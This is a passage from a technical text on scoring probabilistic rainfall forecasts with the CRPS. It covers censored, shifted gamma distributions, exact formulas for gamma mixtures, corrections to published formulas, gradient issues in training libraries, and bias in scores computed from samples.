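The first term is the Brier score for a dry day, and the second is the score of the amount distribution, counted only on wet days. The constant λ, in millimetres, sets the balance between them. If the true probability of zero is q0 and the true amounts follow G, a forecaster who reports p0 and G' has a regret of

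λ(p0 − q0)² + (1 − q0) ∫₀^∞ (G' − G)² dx.

The score is therefore proper. Amount errors now count in proportion to the true chance of rain instead of its square. With rain on one day in ten, doubling the forecast amounts raises the expected score by 0.098 mm, compared with 0.010 mm under the CRPS. The regret also has no cross term, so an error in the amounts cannot make a wrong p0 score better than the true one. In the earlier example with doubled amounts, the CRPS was best at a p0 of 0.61, whereas the two-part score is best at the true value of 0.4.

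The analyst has to fix λ in advance. Setting λ to CRPS(G, 0) for a typical wet-day distribution (2.5 mm in the example) penalizes an error in p0 as much as the CRPS does. Computing λ from each forecaster's own G would be a mistake, because forecasters could then reduce their occurrence penalty by predicting smaller amounts.

More seriously, the two-part score treats zero and a trace of rain as completely different outcomes. Berrocal and colleagues' data set records anything below 0.01 inch (about 0.25 mm) as zero, so a true amount close to that limit could be recorded as either 0 or 0.25 mm. For the example forecast with λ = 2.5, the two-part score is 0.90 mm if the record is 0 and 2.65 mm if it is 0.25 mm. The CRPS is 0.90 mm and 0.85 mm, respectively. A score that nearly triples because of a gauge's resolution is hard to defend for rainfall, though it could suit a quantity for which zero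 is a different kind of event, such as the amount claimed on an insurance policy.

For rainfall, it seems better to rank forecasts by the full CRPS on all days and report its parts alongside it. Berrocal and colleagues did this for occurrence. They computed the CRPS over 66,663 forecasts of daily precipitation in 2004, issued 48 hours ahead, including the dry cases, and gave the Brier score for occurrence in a separate column. The table converts their CRPS values from hundredths of an inch. The power-transformed normal model generates both zeros and amounts from a single normal variable, and the version shown is the better of the two they tried.

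| Forecast | CRPS (mm) | Brier score for occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Past observations (climatology) | 1.83 | 0.222 |
| Ensemble of eight numerical forecasts | 1.72 | 0.271 |
| Power-transformed normal | 1.40 | 0.148 |
| Point mass and gamma | 1.30 | 0.148 |

The last two forecasts tie on occurrence, so the difference of 0.10 mm in their CRPS must come from thresholds above zero. Berrocal and colleagues suggest that a single variable driving both occurrence and amount is not flexible enough. The uncorrected ensemble beats climatology on the CRPS but is worse at predicting whether it will rain. Its members predict rain too often. The member that Berrocal and colleagues considered best gave a positive amount in 61% of cases over 2003 and 2004, when 34% of the observations were positive.

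## Zeros produced by censoring a shifted gamma

A gamma distribution can produce both the zeros and the amounts from a single variable, as the power-transformed normal model does in Berrocal and colleagues' comparison. *Statistical Postprocessing of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts by Fitting Censored, Shifted Gamma Distributions* (Scheuerer and Hamill, 2015) shifts the gamma to the left, so that part of it lies below zero, and counts every negative value as a dry day.

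### Inflation, censoring and truncation

The gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 0.5 per millimetre has a mean of 4 mm. Shifted 2 mm to the left, it starts at −2 mm and has 26.4% of its probability below zero. *Censoring* replaces every negative value with zero, which turns the 26.4% into a point mass and leaves the density above zero unchanged. *Truncation* discards the negative values and divides the remaining density by 0.736 to make the total probability 1, so there is no point mass. *Zero inflation* mixes the original, unshifted gamma with a point mass at zero, which can be any size and is also 26.4% in the table.

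| | Zero-inflated | Censored | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exactly zero | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0 |
| Chance of a trace (above 0, at most 0.5 mm) | 0.019 | 0.091 | 0.124 |
| Mean on wet days (mm) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| CRPS if the day is dry (mm) | 1.35 | 0.88 | 1.63 |
| CRPS if 4 mm falls (mm) | 1.06 | 1.46 | 0.98 |
| CRPS if 10 mm falls (mm) | 5.61 | 6.54 | 5.73 |

The censored and truncated forecasts have the same distribution of amounts on wet days. A censored forecast is therefore also a mixture of a point mass at zero and the truncated distribution, so the three-term formula for zero-inflated forecasts applies to it. For 4 mm, that formula gives 1.06 + 0.72 − 0.32 = 1.46 mm. With censoring, however, the forecaster cannot choose p0 and the distribution of positive amounts independently.

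When the gamma shape is above 1, the zero-inflated forecast gives very little probability to traces of rain, because the gamma density falls to zero as the amount does. Censoring a shifted gamma places zero rainfall at a point where the density is positive and finite for any shape. The logarithmic score therefore stays finite as the amount approaches zero, and shapes of 0.99 and 1.01 no longer behave differently there.

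The word "censoring" comes from data with hidden values. Messner, Mayr and Zeileis (2015), in *Heteroscedastic Censored and Truncated Regression with crch*, give the example of a wind gauge that only works above a minimum wind speed. If it records slower winds as "at or below the minimum", the data are censored, and if it omits them, the data are truncated. On a dry day, however, no value is hidden, because the rainfall really was zero. Sigrist and Stahel (2010), in *Using The Censored Gamma Distribution for Modeling Fractional Response Variables*, defend censoring as a way to model such genuine zeros, and point out that Tobin used it this way in 1958 for household spending on durable goods. They suggest thinking of the uncensored variable as a potential for rain, slightly negative in cloudy weather and far below zero in very dry weather. This interpretation may help in building a model,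 but it does not affect the CRPS.

Outcomes that are themselves censored need a different remedy. In a survival study that ends at a fixed time, the survival times of patients who are still alive are unknown. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) censors the forecast at that same cut-off, so the integral in the CRPS stops there. If the cut-off varies between patients, the part of the integral after an observed death weights each time by the probability that the patient would still have been under observation. Similarly, for a rain gauge that records everything below 0.25 mm as zero, the analyst could start the integral at 0.25 mm, where the forecast and record become comparable.

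### One spread parameter for zeros and amounts

Scheuerer and Hamill wanted a family of distributions whose skewness changes with the forecast amount, because actual rainfall is strongly skewed to the right when the predicted amount is small and becomes more symmetric as it grows. A gamma distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has shape μ²/σ² and skewness 2σ/μ. Since σ grows more slowly than μ in rainfall forecasts, the skewness falls as μ grows. But a gamma variable is never negative, so censoring it at zero would do nothing. Shifting the distribution left by δ puts some probability below zero.

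With μ and δ fixed, σ determines both the chance of a dry day and the chance of heavy rain. Scheuerer and Hamill argue that this is appropriate because a forecaster who expects 1 mm but is very unsure should allow for much more rain and also for none. The table shows the effect of σ when the mean before shifting is 4 mm and the shift is 2 mm.

| Standard deviation σ (mm) | Shape | Chance of a dry day | Chance of more than 10 mm |
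|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 2.83 | 2 | 26% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 39% | 5.0% |

If the shift is larger than the mean, a larger σ can instead lower the chance of a dry day. With a shift of 6 mm, the same three values of σ give chances of 85%, 80% and 78%. This is also reasonable, because a forecaster who is less sure of a dry day should give rain a higher chance.

With such large shifts, all positive amounts come from the far tail of the gamma. Scheuerer and Hamill found it unnatural to deform such a curve into a forecast of probable rain, so they do not let the shift exceed the mean when they fit the long-run distribution at a location. Under this limit, an exponential distribution can assign zero a probability of at most 63%, so a drier place needs a smaller shape. A shape of 0.1 allows up to 83%. For grid points where it rains in fewer than one in 200 of the 12-hour periods,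 they use default values that imply a shape of about 0.00075.

Scheuerer and Hamill concede that a two-part model, which treats occurrence and amount separately, is more flexible, but they see a drawback in having no single parameter that measures uncertainty. A comparison by Messner and colleagues suggests that the flexibility can be worth having. They fitted three-day rainfall totals at Innsbruck, using forecasts issued five to eight days ahead and a logistic distribution for the square root of the amount. The two-part model had an AIC of 17,744.8, compared with 17,850.3 for the censored one. A lower AIC is better, and the measure already includes a penalty for the two-part model's three extra parameters.

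Sigrist and Stahel studied losses on more than 5,000 insured contracts, as a share of the maximum the insurer could have to pay. About 52% of the contracts led to no loss and 15% to a full loss, so they censored the gamma at both ends. They then tried two extensions, one with separate parameters for the chance of zero and for the positive losses, and one that adds zeros to those that censoring produces. Each extension raised the log-likelihood by more than 200 and added 13 coefficients. The version with extra zeros fitted best, perhaps because clients filed some claims only to meet a deadline.

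One of their predictors shows why the plain censored model performed poorly. When a contractor defaulted one standard deviation later in the life of the contract, the chance of no loss rose by about six percentage points, but the average loss hardly changed. In their censored model, each predictor acts on the scale of the gamma, and a larger scale always means both fewer zeros and larger losses.

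The evidence is mixed. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts*, trained a neural network to forecast three-hour rainfall on a grid over southern France. The network had a slightly better CRPS when its output was a censored, shifted gamma than when it was a separate point mass and a truncated normal. This is a weak test of the two constructions, because the underlying distributions also differed and the truncated normal seemed numerically unstable in one area. A rainfall forecaster with plenty of data should probably try both constructions.

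### The exact formula

The CRPS of a censored, shifted gamma has a closed form, which Scheuerer and Hamill published as their equation (10). It is simplest in units of the scale, 1/β. In these units the rate is 1, the shift is c = βδ, and an outcome y lies at u = βy + c on the original gamma curve. For the rest of this derivation, let G be the gamma distribution function with shape α and rate 1, H the one with shape α + 1 and rate 1, and K the one with shape 2α and rate 2. The forecast is F(x) = G(βx + c) for x ≥ 0, with p0 = G(c) and w = 1 − p0. Then

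β CRPS(F, y) = u(2G(u) − 1) − c p0² + α(1 − p0² + 2p0 H(c) − 2H(u)) − (1 − K(c))/B(½, α).

Scheuerer and Hamill, who use k for the shape, write K(c) as F_2k(2c), the gamma distribution function with shape 2k and unit scale, evaluated at 2c.

The derivation starts from a dry day. The score is then the integral of (1 − F)² over the positive amounts, which in the new units is the integral of (1 − G)² from c to infinity. Write g and h for the densities of G and H. Integrating by parts, and using t g(t) = α h(t), gives

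β CRPS(F, 0) = −c w² + 2α ∫_c^∞ (1 − G) h dt.

A second integration by parts turns the remaining integral into

w(1 − H(c)) − ∫_c^∞ (1 − H) g dt.

The plain gamma formula without H relied on the identity H = G − h (in units with rate 1). It applies here too, and splits the last integral into ½w² plus the integral of the product g h. That product is

g(t) h(t) = t^(2α−1) e^(−2t) / (Γ(α) Γ(α + 1)),

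which is a constant times the gamma density with shape 2α and rate 2. Multiplying two gamma densities adds their rates and, apart from a loss of 1, their shapes, and this is where the doubled shape and rate in the formula come from. The integral of g h from c upwards is therefore a constant times 1 − K(c). By the duplication formula for the gamma function, 2α times this constant is 1/B(½, α). Collecting terms,

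β CRPS(F, 0) = 2αw(1 − H(c)) − (α + c)w² − (1 − K(c))/B(½, α).

The score for any positive outcome y is the score for an outcome of zero plus the integral of 2F − 1 from 0 to y, as for every forecast of a non-negative quantity. The integral of G is tG − αH, and the sum simplifies to the full formula.

In the example with shape 2, rate 0.5 and a shift of 2 mm, c is 1 and w is 2/e. The three terms of the dry-day score are 20/e², −12/e² and −4.75/e². They add up to 3.25/e², and dividing by the rate gives 0.88 mm, the value in the first table. For other outcomes, the formula reduces to

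CRPS(F, y) = y − 3.535 + (4.415 + 0.736y) e^(−y/2).

The zero-inflated and censored forecasts in the first table have the same p0, but their wet-day means are 4 mm and 3 mm respectively. If one is true and the forecaster issues the other, the regret is w²/8, or 0.068 mm. This is about 4% of the unavoidable score when the zero-inflated forecast is true.

### Two checks

If the shift is zero, then c, p0, H(c) and K(c) are all zero, and the formula reduces to Scheuerer and Möller's formula for the plain gamma, in units of the scale.

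That check is blind to any term that vanishes with the shift. For a second one, set α = 1, which makes the gamma exponential. An exponential variable has no memory: if it exceeds δ, the excess over δ has the same exponential distribution as the variable itself. Shifting and censoring it therefore changes nothing about the amounts on wet days, and the result is exactly a zero-inflated exponential with w = e^(−c). For α = 1, 1 − H(c) is (1 + c)w and 1 − K(c) is (1 + 2c)w², so the dry-day score is

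2(1 + c)w² − (1 + c)w² − ½(1 + 2c)w² = ½w².

This agrees with the zero-inflated formula, where the score for a dry day is w² times the exponential's score of ½. Every term in c cancels, so an error in any of them would break the agreement.

Both checks need a scale other than 1, since a misplaced factor of the scale would otherwise have no effect. The shift should also differ from the scale, so that the checks can detect a program that uses one in place of the other.

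### Errors and conventions in published versions

Sources differ on the sign of the shift δ. Scheuerer and Hamill introduce δ as a positive number, but their distribution function contains y − δ, and they later require δ to be zero or negative. Pic and colleagues also use a negative δ. Baran and Nemoda (2015), in *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model*, and the Python package scoringrules use y + δ with a positive δ. Entering the shift with the wrong sign moves the gamma to the right, which removes the point mass at zero. If the software returns zero for the gamma distribution function at negative values, the score for a dry day in the example would then be 4.5 mm instead of 0.88 mm.

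The scoringrules documentation gives a test score of 0.5411 for shape 0.5, rate 2, shift 0.3 and an outcome of 0.7. The formula above gives the same score, which is easy to verify because a gamma distribution function with shape 0.5 is an error function.

The version of the formula in Pic and colleagues' appendix fails both checks. It multiplies the whole expression by the scale θ = 1/β, but also multiplies two of the four terms inside by θ. If amounts are in millimetres, those two terms are in square millimetres. On the test case, the printed formula gives 0.646 instead of 0.541. For the unshifted gamma with shape 2 and scale 2 mm, it gives a dry-day score of 5 mm instead of 2.5 mm. The error disappears when θ = 1. It may well be confined to the appendix, in which case it would not affect their forecasts.

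In some places, Baran and Nemoda's formula for the CRPS has the shift where the scale belongs, as a subscript of the gamma distribution function. With the scale restored, the formula is right. Their density has a more substantive error. Under censoring, the point mass at zero is the shifted gamma's probability below zero, so the density above zero needs no extra factor, as in Sigrist and Stahel's version. Baran and Nemoda multiply it by w, as if the point mass had been added to the gamma separately, which makes the total probability p0 + w² instead of 1.

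The mean that Baran and Nemoda state has the same extra factor. The correct mean of the censored forecast, back in the original units, is

(α/β)(1 − H(c)) − δw.

In the example, this is 2.21 mm, whereas their expression gives 1.62 mm. Pic and colleagues copy that expression but use a negative shift, which turns the subtraction into an addition and gives 3.79 mm. Anyone who estimates parameters by matching means should therefore use the formula above.

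### A family with a built-in point mass

A distribution can also have a point mass at zero without any shift or censoring. Gross and Möller (2024), in *The Zero Degree of Freedom Non-Central Chi Squared Distribution for Ensemble Postprocessing*, tested such a family for rainfall. Their distribution describes a day's total rainfall when the number of showers is Poisson with mean λ/2 and each shower brings an exponential amount with mean 2σ, where σ is now a scale parameter. The total is zero if there are no showers, which has probability e^(−λ/2). Given j ≥ 1 showers, it has a gamma distribution with shape j and rate 1/(2σ).

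The mean is σλ and the variance is 4σ²λ. With only two parameters, the family ties the chance of zero to the amounts even more tightly than the censored, shifted gamma, which has three. The two distributions can still be close. Matching the censored example's chance of zero and its mean of 2.21 mm requires averages of 1.33 showers and 1.66 mm per shower, which gives a variance of 7.3, compared with 6.9 for the censored gamma. In 1985, Siegel had fitted the same family to January snowfall in Seattle.

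Gross and Möller compared the new family with the censored, shifted gamma and a censored extreme-value distribution at 12 German stations. They forecast daily rainfall one day ahead from the 50-member ECMWF ensemble, refitting each model on the previous 30 days, and scored the forecasts over 731 days. The new family had the lowest mean CRPS at eight stations, the censored gamma at three and the raw ensemble at one.

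The margin was mostly small, and a few extreme scores exaggerate it. At Berlin-Tegel, the censored gamma averaged 1.72 mm against 0.75 mm for the new family, but without one day that scored 686 mm, the censored gamma's average falls to 0.78 mm. Artern has a similar outlier of 153 mm. At the other ten stations, the new family was better by only 0.015 mm on average, or about 1%. Gross and Möller could find no reason for the outliers. A score of 686 mm is possible only if the forecast had a mean of hundreds of millimetres, so the fitting procedure probably failed on that day, which is a practical disadvantage of the censored gamma as they fitted it but not necessarily of the distribution.

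The new family also did better for heavy rain. For the event "more than 20 mm", the miscalibration part of its Brier score was 0.0010, compared with 0.0017 for the censored gamma, and its discrimination was slightly higher.

Its main disadvantage was that it took much longer to fit than the two censored models, because Gross and Möller had no closed form for the CRPS and integrated numerically at every step. But the distribution is a mixture of a point mass and gammas with a common rate, so its CRPS can also be written as a sum over the components and pairs of components.

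## Mixtures of gammas and scores computed from samples

A single gamma distribution has to cover both drizzle and downpours, and it often fits one of them badly. A forecaster can instead mix several gammas, each with its own shape, rate and weight, and keep the point mass at zero. The CRPS of such a forecast has an exact formula that is not much longer than the one for a single gamma. Thomas Hamill, who co-developed the censored, shifted gamma, built two systems that make such forecasts for The Weather Company in 2026. He trained both by maximum likelihood, partly because he thought the CRPS had no exact formula.

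### Two rainfall systems

In *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast*, Hamill (2026) starts from a single run of the company's weather model instead of an ensemble. A neural network takes maps of predicted rain, terrain and humidity over the contiguous United States and returns six numbers for every point on a 4 km grid: the probability of a dry hour, the weight of the first gamma, and the shape and scale of each of the two gammas. The training targets are hourly rainfall maps that combine radar, gauges and satellites.

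Swapping the two gammas would leave the forecast unchanged, which can interfere with training, so Hamill forces the second shape to exceed the first by at least 0.5. The first gamma can still have the larger mean because the scales are unconstrained, although Hamill writes that it always represents lighter rain. For example, a first gamma with shape 1 and scale 4 mm has a mean of 4 mm, while a second with shape 2 and scale 1 mm has a mean of 2 mm.

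Hamill compared the network's forecasts for four months of 2025 with those of a simpler method, which sets the chance of rain to the share of nearby grid points where the weather model predicts it. Both methods were reliable, but the network had the higher Brier skill score relative to climatology, and its advantage was greatest in the mountains. For forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in an hour over the roughest tenth of the terrain, its skill was 25% to 55% higher, depending on the lead time.

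The first version needed 192 separately trained networks, one for each month and three-hour step. Hamill (2026), in *Methodological Changes to the Attention ResUNet Hourly Precipitation Postprocessor*, replaced them with four, one per season, and extended the forecasts from 48 to 72 hours. For forecasts twelve hours ahead, the skill score rose from 0.40 to 0.43 for precipitation above 0.25 mm and from 0.10 to 0.12 for precipitation above 5 mm.

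The second system forecasts six-hour totals. Adding up six hourly forecasts is difficult because the hours are not independent: wet hours tend to come together. In *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, Hamill (2026) trained a small network, with about 50,000 parameters, to combine the six hourly distributions with information on the terrain, the season and the texture of the predicted rain. The network outputs a probability of zero and three gammas. He trained it on the first nine days of each month of 2025 and tested it on the days from the twelfth onwards. The baseline draws 50 amounts from each hourly forecast and adds them up as if the hours were independent.

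The network had a higher skill score than the baseline at every threshold and forecast horizon. For rain above 0.25 mm, its lead grew from 0.029 at 6 hours to 0.063 at 72 hours. The lead was about 0.02 for rain above 2.5 mm and between 0.015 and 0.02 for rain above 10 mm. The gain is almost entirely in calibration, since the two methods rank cases by risk in nearly the same order. When the network gave a 90% chance of more than 0.25 mm twelve hours ahead, it rained that much about 90% of the time, compared with 77% for the baseline. The network was less well calibrated for heavy rain two days ahead, when events it gave a 50% chance happened 55% of the time.

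These results may slightly overstate the network's skill, because Hamill chose parts of the design by comparing scores over the same 2025 test period. At 72 hours, the network with his usual random seed only tied with the baseline for heavy rain, so he used one with a better seed. He discloses both choices.

### The distance between two gammas

Hamill writes in the hourly paper that the CRPS of his mixture "has no closed-form expression", and in the six-hourly paper that it "lacks a simple closed-form expression". He argues that training on the CRPS would therefore require a numerical integral or random draws for every grid point at every step, whereas the likelihood requires only the gamma density.

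Wadsworth and Niemi (2025) prove in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior* that, for a mixture, the first term of the two-draw form of the CRPS is a weighted average of the components' distances to the outcome, and the second is a weighted average of the distances between pairs of components. The distance from a gamma to the outcome and the mean difference of a single gamma are already known, so an exact formula for a mixture of gammas requires only the average distance between two gammas with different shapes and rates.

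Let X have shape a and rate β1, and let Y, independent of X, have shape b and rate β2. The distance |X − Y| is X − Y if X is larger and Y − X if it is not, so

E|X − Y| = E[X(2·1{X > Y} − 1)] + E[Y(1 − 2·1{X > Y})].

Multiplying a gamma density by the amount gives the mean times a gamma density with one more unit of shape. The average of X·1{X > Y} is therefore a/β1 times the probability that X* exceeds Y, where X* has shape a + 1 and rate β1. To find this probability, rescale both amounts to rate 1, as β1X* and β2Y. The share of β2Y in their sum has a beta distribution with parameters b and a + 1, and X* exceeds Y exactly when this share is below

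x = β2/(β1 + β2).

The *regularised incomplete beta function* I_x(p, q) is the probability that a beta variable with parameters p and q is at most x, so the probability is I_x(b, a + 1). The same argument for Y gives I_x(b + 1, a), and

E|X − Y| = (a/β1)(2I_x(b, a + 1) − 1) + (b/β2)(1 − 2I_x(b + 1, a)).

Exponentials with means of 1 and 0.5 provide a check. Here a = b = 1, β1 = 1, β2 = 2 and x = 2/3, so I_x(1, 2) = 8/9 and I_x(2, 1) = 4/9, and the distance is 7/9 + 1/18 = 5/6. The means of the larger and smaller amounts give the same distance. The smaller is exponential with rate 3, so its mean is 1/3. The two original means add up to 3/2, so the larger has a mean of 3/2 − 1/3 = 7/6, and the difference is 7/6 − 1/3 = 5/6.

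The two incomplete beta functions differ from I_x(b, a) only by elementary terms. Substituting these gives a version that needs just one:

E|X − Y| = (a/β1 − b/β2)(2I_x(b, a) − 1) + 2(1/β1 + 1/β2) x^b (1 − x)^a / B(a, b).

If both gammas are the same, the first term vanishes and the second becomes the mean difference of a single gamma.

Economists had come close to this formula. *Inequality measures in kinetic exchange models of wealth distributions* (2015) gives the Gini coefficient of a mixture of two gammas with different shapes and scales, but leaves the cross terms as integrals. Each integral is the probability that one gamma variable exceeds another, which is an incomplete beta function. *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* evaluates the mean difference when all the gammas have the same rate, increasing a shape parameter by one as in the derivation above,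 and mentions different rates as a possible extension. The general formula reproduces that result when β1 = β2, which gives x = ½. Vila, Saulo and Quintino (2026), in *Income inequality estimation with gamma mixtures*, still treat different rates only by simulation.

The corresponding formula for normal distributions is well known. Wadsworth and Niemi credit it to Li and colleagues in 2019, and *A probabilistic view on rupture predictability* (2022) derives it for earthquake forecasts. The R package of Jordan and colleagues includes mixtures of normals but not of gammas, which may help explain why Hamill assumed no formula existed.

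### The full formula

Suppose the wet amounts follow gamma j with probability v_j. Write A_j(y) for the average distance from gamma j to the outcome, D_jk for the average distance between gammas j and k, and μ for the mean wet amount, Σ v_j α_j/β_j. As before, p0 is the probability of zero and w = 1 − p0. The point mass acts as one more component, at a distance of y from the outcome and α_j/β_j, on average, from gamma j. Then

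CRPS(F, y) = p0 y + w Σ v_j A_j(y) − p0 w μ − ½w² Σ Σ v_j v_k D_jk.

The double sum runs over all ordered pairs, including each gamma with itself. The ingredients are

A_j(y) = y(2G_j(y) − 1) − (α_j/β_j)(2H_j(y) − 1) and D_jj = 2/(β_j B(½, α_j)),

and the formula for two different gammas gives the other D_jk. With a single gamma, the expression reduces to the zero-inflated formula.

In this example, the chance of a dry day is still 40%, and the wet amount comes with equal probability from an exponential distribution with mean 1 mm or a gamma distribution with shape 2, rate 0.5 and mean 4 mm. For this pair, x is 1/3, and the distance between the components is 29/9 mm, or about 3.22 mm. The mean difference is 1 mm for the exponential and 3 mm for the gamma.

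| Quantity (mm) | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 4 | y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0 y | 0 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| w Σ v_j A_j(y) | 1.50 | 1.14 | 1.56 | 4.56 |
| −p0 w μ | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| −½w² Σ Σ v_j v_k D_jk | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| CRPS(F, y) | 0.43 | 0.47 | 2.09 | 7.49 |

The score at zero is easy to confirm without the pair formula. It is the integral of (1 − F)², here

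0.09 ∫₀^∞ (e^(−x) + (1 + x/2)e^(−x/2))² dx = 0.09 × (0.5 + 1.778 + 2.5) = 0.43.

Hamill's earlier statement is therefore wrong, and the later one depends on what counts as simple. For each grid point, the exact CRPS needs two incomplete gamma functions and one incomplete beta function for his hourly forecasts, and three of each for his six-hourly forecasts. Integrating over 50 thresholds would take 100 incomplete gamma functions for the two-gamma forecast. The likelihood still takes less computation than the exact CRPS, but the exact CRPS doesn't need the slow inner loop he wanted to avoid.

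### Derivatives with respect to the shape

To adjust a network's weights during training, the software needs the derivatives of the score with respect to the forecast parameters. Most of these are easy to compute. The score is a polynomial in the probabilities p0 and v_j, and changing a rate only moves the point at which the software evaluates G_j or I_x, so the derivative with respect to the rate involves a gamma or beta density. Derivatives with respect to the shapes are harder, because the derivative of the incomplete gamma function with respect to its shape has no elementary form.

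This causes a problem in PyTorch, the library that Hamill used. According to the documentation for version 1.9, PyTorch cannot yet differentiate the incomplete gamma function with respect to the shape. tillahoffmann notes the same limitation in *Implement gamma cdf*, the change that added the gamma distribution function to the library. Users who try to compute this derivative get an error, and a maintainer in the forum thread *Autograd gamma function* invites one of them to contribute it.

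Dourado Filho, da Silva Neto and colleagues (2025) entered a competition to forecast four-hour rainfall from satellite images, which they describe in *DINOv3 as a Frozen Encoder for CRPS-Oriented Probabilistic Rainfall Nowcasting*. One of their networks produced a probability of rain and a gamma distribution for every pixel, and they also wanted to train it on the average over the whole area. They planned to fit a new gamma to the mean and variance of that average and compare its distribution function with the outcome, but found that PyTorch could not differentiate the function with respect to the gamma's shape parameter. They then tried sorting random draws, which PyTorch can differentiate, into bins with soft edges, but dropped this approach after the gradients grew out of control.

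Their best system assigns a probability to each of 25,601 narrow rainfall bins instead of using gamma distributions. It consists of DINOv3, an image model pre-trained on satellite pictures, and a smaller network on top that outputs the probabilities. They trained it on the ranked probability score, which is a sum over the bins and easy to differentiate. It reached a CRPS of 3.51, compared with 4.76 for the best network trained on the gamma likelihood.

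This comparison is weak evidence about which score is better for training, because the two systems also differ in architecture and bins. When Dourado Filho and colleagues used the same architecture and bins for both, the gamma likelihood did better, with 6.36 against 7.02. The figure of 3.51 is also unstable, since it comes from the sixth pass through the training data and the test score was 6.65 after the seventh.

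JAX, another library for training networks, supplies the missing derivative through its built-in function igamma_grad_a. In R, *pgamma.deriv* in the VGAM package returns first and second derivatives with respect to the shape, and *pgamma.deriv* in the heavy package does the same using a translation of a published Fortran routine. These functions cover only the incomplete gamma function, but the distance between two gammas also requires shape derivatives of the incomplete beta function.

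A simple workaround for both functions is to evaluate the whole score with each shape slightly increased and slightly decreased, then divide the difference in score by the difference between the two shape values. This takes four extra evaluations per grid point for two gammas and six for three, preferably in double precision because the differences are small. The hourly network has about 30 million weights, but it needs these extra evaluations only for the two shapes at each grid point. The library can compute the remaining derivatives by the chain rule as usual.

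Differentiable draws offer another route. Think of a draw X as the amount at which G(X) equals some fixed random number. If the shape α increases, G changes, and X has to move to compensate. Its derivative is

dX/dα = −(∂G/∂α)/g(X).

A library that can differentiate gamma draws can thus be used to compute the missing derivative, by multiplying the derivative of a draw by −g. One can also draw from each gamma separately and average the distances, as Wadsworth and Niemi's result allows. The mixture weights then enter the score exactly, and there is no need to differentiate the random choice of component.

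Numerical integration, which Hamill mentions as the alternative to a formula, evaluates G at many thresholds and needs the same derivative at each one. A programmer could compute G by summing slices of the density, which PyTorch can differentiate, but for shapes below 1 the density grows without limit near zero, so the first slice needs special care.

### Scoring from a sample

Many forecasts exist only as a sample of m values X_1, …, X_m, such as a weather ensemble or the output of a Bayesian simulation. The usual approach is to treat the sample as a distribution with probability 1/m on each value, which gives the *plug-in* score:

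(1/m) Σ |X_i − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |X_i − X_j|.

The double sum takes about m² operations. Jordan and colleagues use an equivalent form that first sorts the sample, so that X_(1) is the smallest value:

(2/m²) Σ (X_(i) − y)(m·1{y < X_(i)} − i + ½).

Sorting takes about m log m operations, and the sum takes only about m. For the sample 0, 1 and 5 mm and an outcome of 2 mm, both forms give 8/9 mm, or about 0.89 mm.

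If the sample stands for a larger distribution F, the plug-in score is too high on average. The double sum includes each value's distance to itself, which is always zero, so it underestimates the mean difference by a factor of (m − 1)/m. The average excess is

E|X − X'|/(2m).

The zero-inflated example with one gamma has a mean difference of 3 mm. With ten draws, the average excess is 3/20 = 0.15 mm, a tenth of the unavoidable score of 1.50 mm. With 50 draws it is 0.03 mm.

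Dividing the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m² gives the *fair* score, which is unbiased if the draws are independent. At thresholds below the outcome, the CRPS integrates F², the probability that two independent draws both fall at or below the threshold. The fair score replaces this with the proportion of pairs of different draws that do so. Above the outcome, it uses the proportion of pairs that both lie above the threshold. In the example with 0, 1 and 5 mm, only thresholds between 1 and 2 mm contribute. One of the three pairs lies below them, so the fair score is 0.33 mm. The fair score is never negative, but a single value can be misleading because two draws on opposite sides of the outcome score zero however far apart they are.

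The plug-in score suits cases where users receive, say, ten numbers and treat them as the forecast, because it is exactly the CRPS of what they received. The fair score is better for judging the model that generated the numbers, or for comparing models with samples of different sizes.

Fitting a model with the plug-in score of a small sample makes its forecasts too narrow, because the score subtracts too little for spread. Suppose the truth is exponential with a mean of 1 mm, and the forecaster can choose the mean s of an exponential from which to draw m values. The expected plug-in score is

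s − 1 + 2/(s + 1) − (s/2)(1 − 1/m).

Its minimum is at s = 0.91 for ten draws and s = 0.63 for two. With the fair score, the minimum is at the true value, s = 1.

The same bias probably affects the baseline in Hamill's six-hourly comparison. If an event has a forecast probability of p, its frequency among m draws has a variance of p(1 − p)/m, which is added to the expected Brier score. For calibrated forecasts, the average of p(1 − p) equals the Brier score, so using 50 draws raises the score by 2%. That lowers the skill score by between 0.01 and 0.02 if the skill is between 0 and 0.5. The network's lead for more than 2.5 mm and more than 10 mm is only about 0.02, so the small number of draws might account for much of it. Using more draws would show how much. This estimate is rough because the baseline was not well calibrated. The small number of draws cannot explain the larger lead for more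 than 0.25 mm, or why events that the baseline gave a 90% probability occurred only 77% of the time.

### Choosing and checking a method

Scores computed from samples also have random error. On a dry day, the zero-inflated example has an exact score of 0.90 mm, and the standard error of a score from m independent draws is about 1.74/√m. This is 0.17 mm for 100 draws and 0.017 mm for 10,000. Averaging over many days reduces the random error but not the bias of the plug-in score. If the standard error were the same every day, averaging over 1,000 days with 100 draws each would reduce it to less than 0.006 mm, while the bias would remain at 0.015 mm.

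Large samples are good enough for most comparisons. Jordan and colleagues scored forecasts of US economic growth for the four quarters of 2014, using 20,000 simulated values for each quarter. They compared the sample score with the exact score of the mixture of 20,000 normal distributions from which the values came. The scores ranged from 0.7 to 3.5, and the sample and exact scores differed by at most 0.011. The exact score can also take longer to compute, because its formula has a term for each of the roughly 200 million pairs of components, while sorting 20,000 draws takes a fraction of a second.

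For a forecast with a known distribution function and only a few thousand outcomes to score, numerical integration is accurate and easy to program. The integral should be split at the outcome y, because the integrand jumps there from F² to (1 − F)². A trapezium rule that ignores the jump can be wrong by up to half a step times |2F(y) − 1|. In the zero-inflated example, with steps of 1 mm and an outcome of 10 mm, this limit is nearly 0.5 mm. Exact formulas matter more in training, where the software computes the score millions of times and small errors can make the optimizer change the parameters in the wrong direction.

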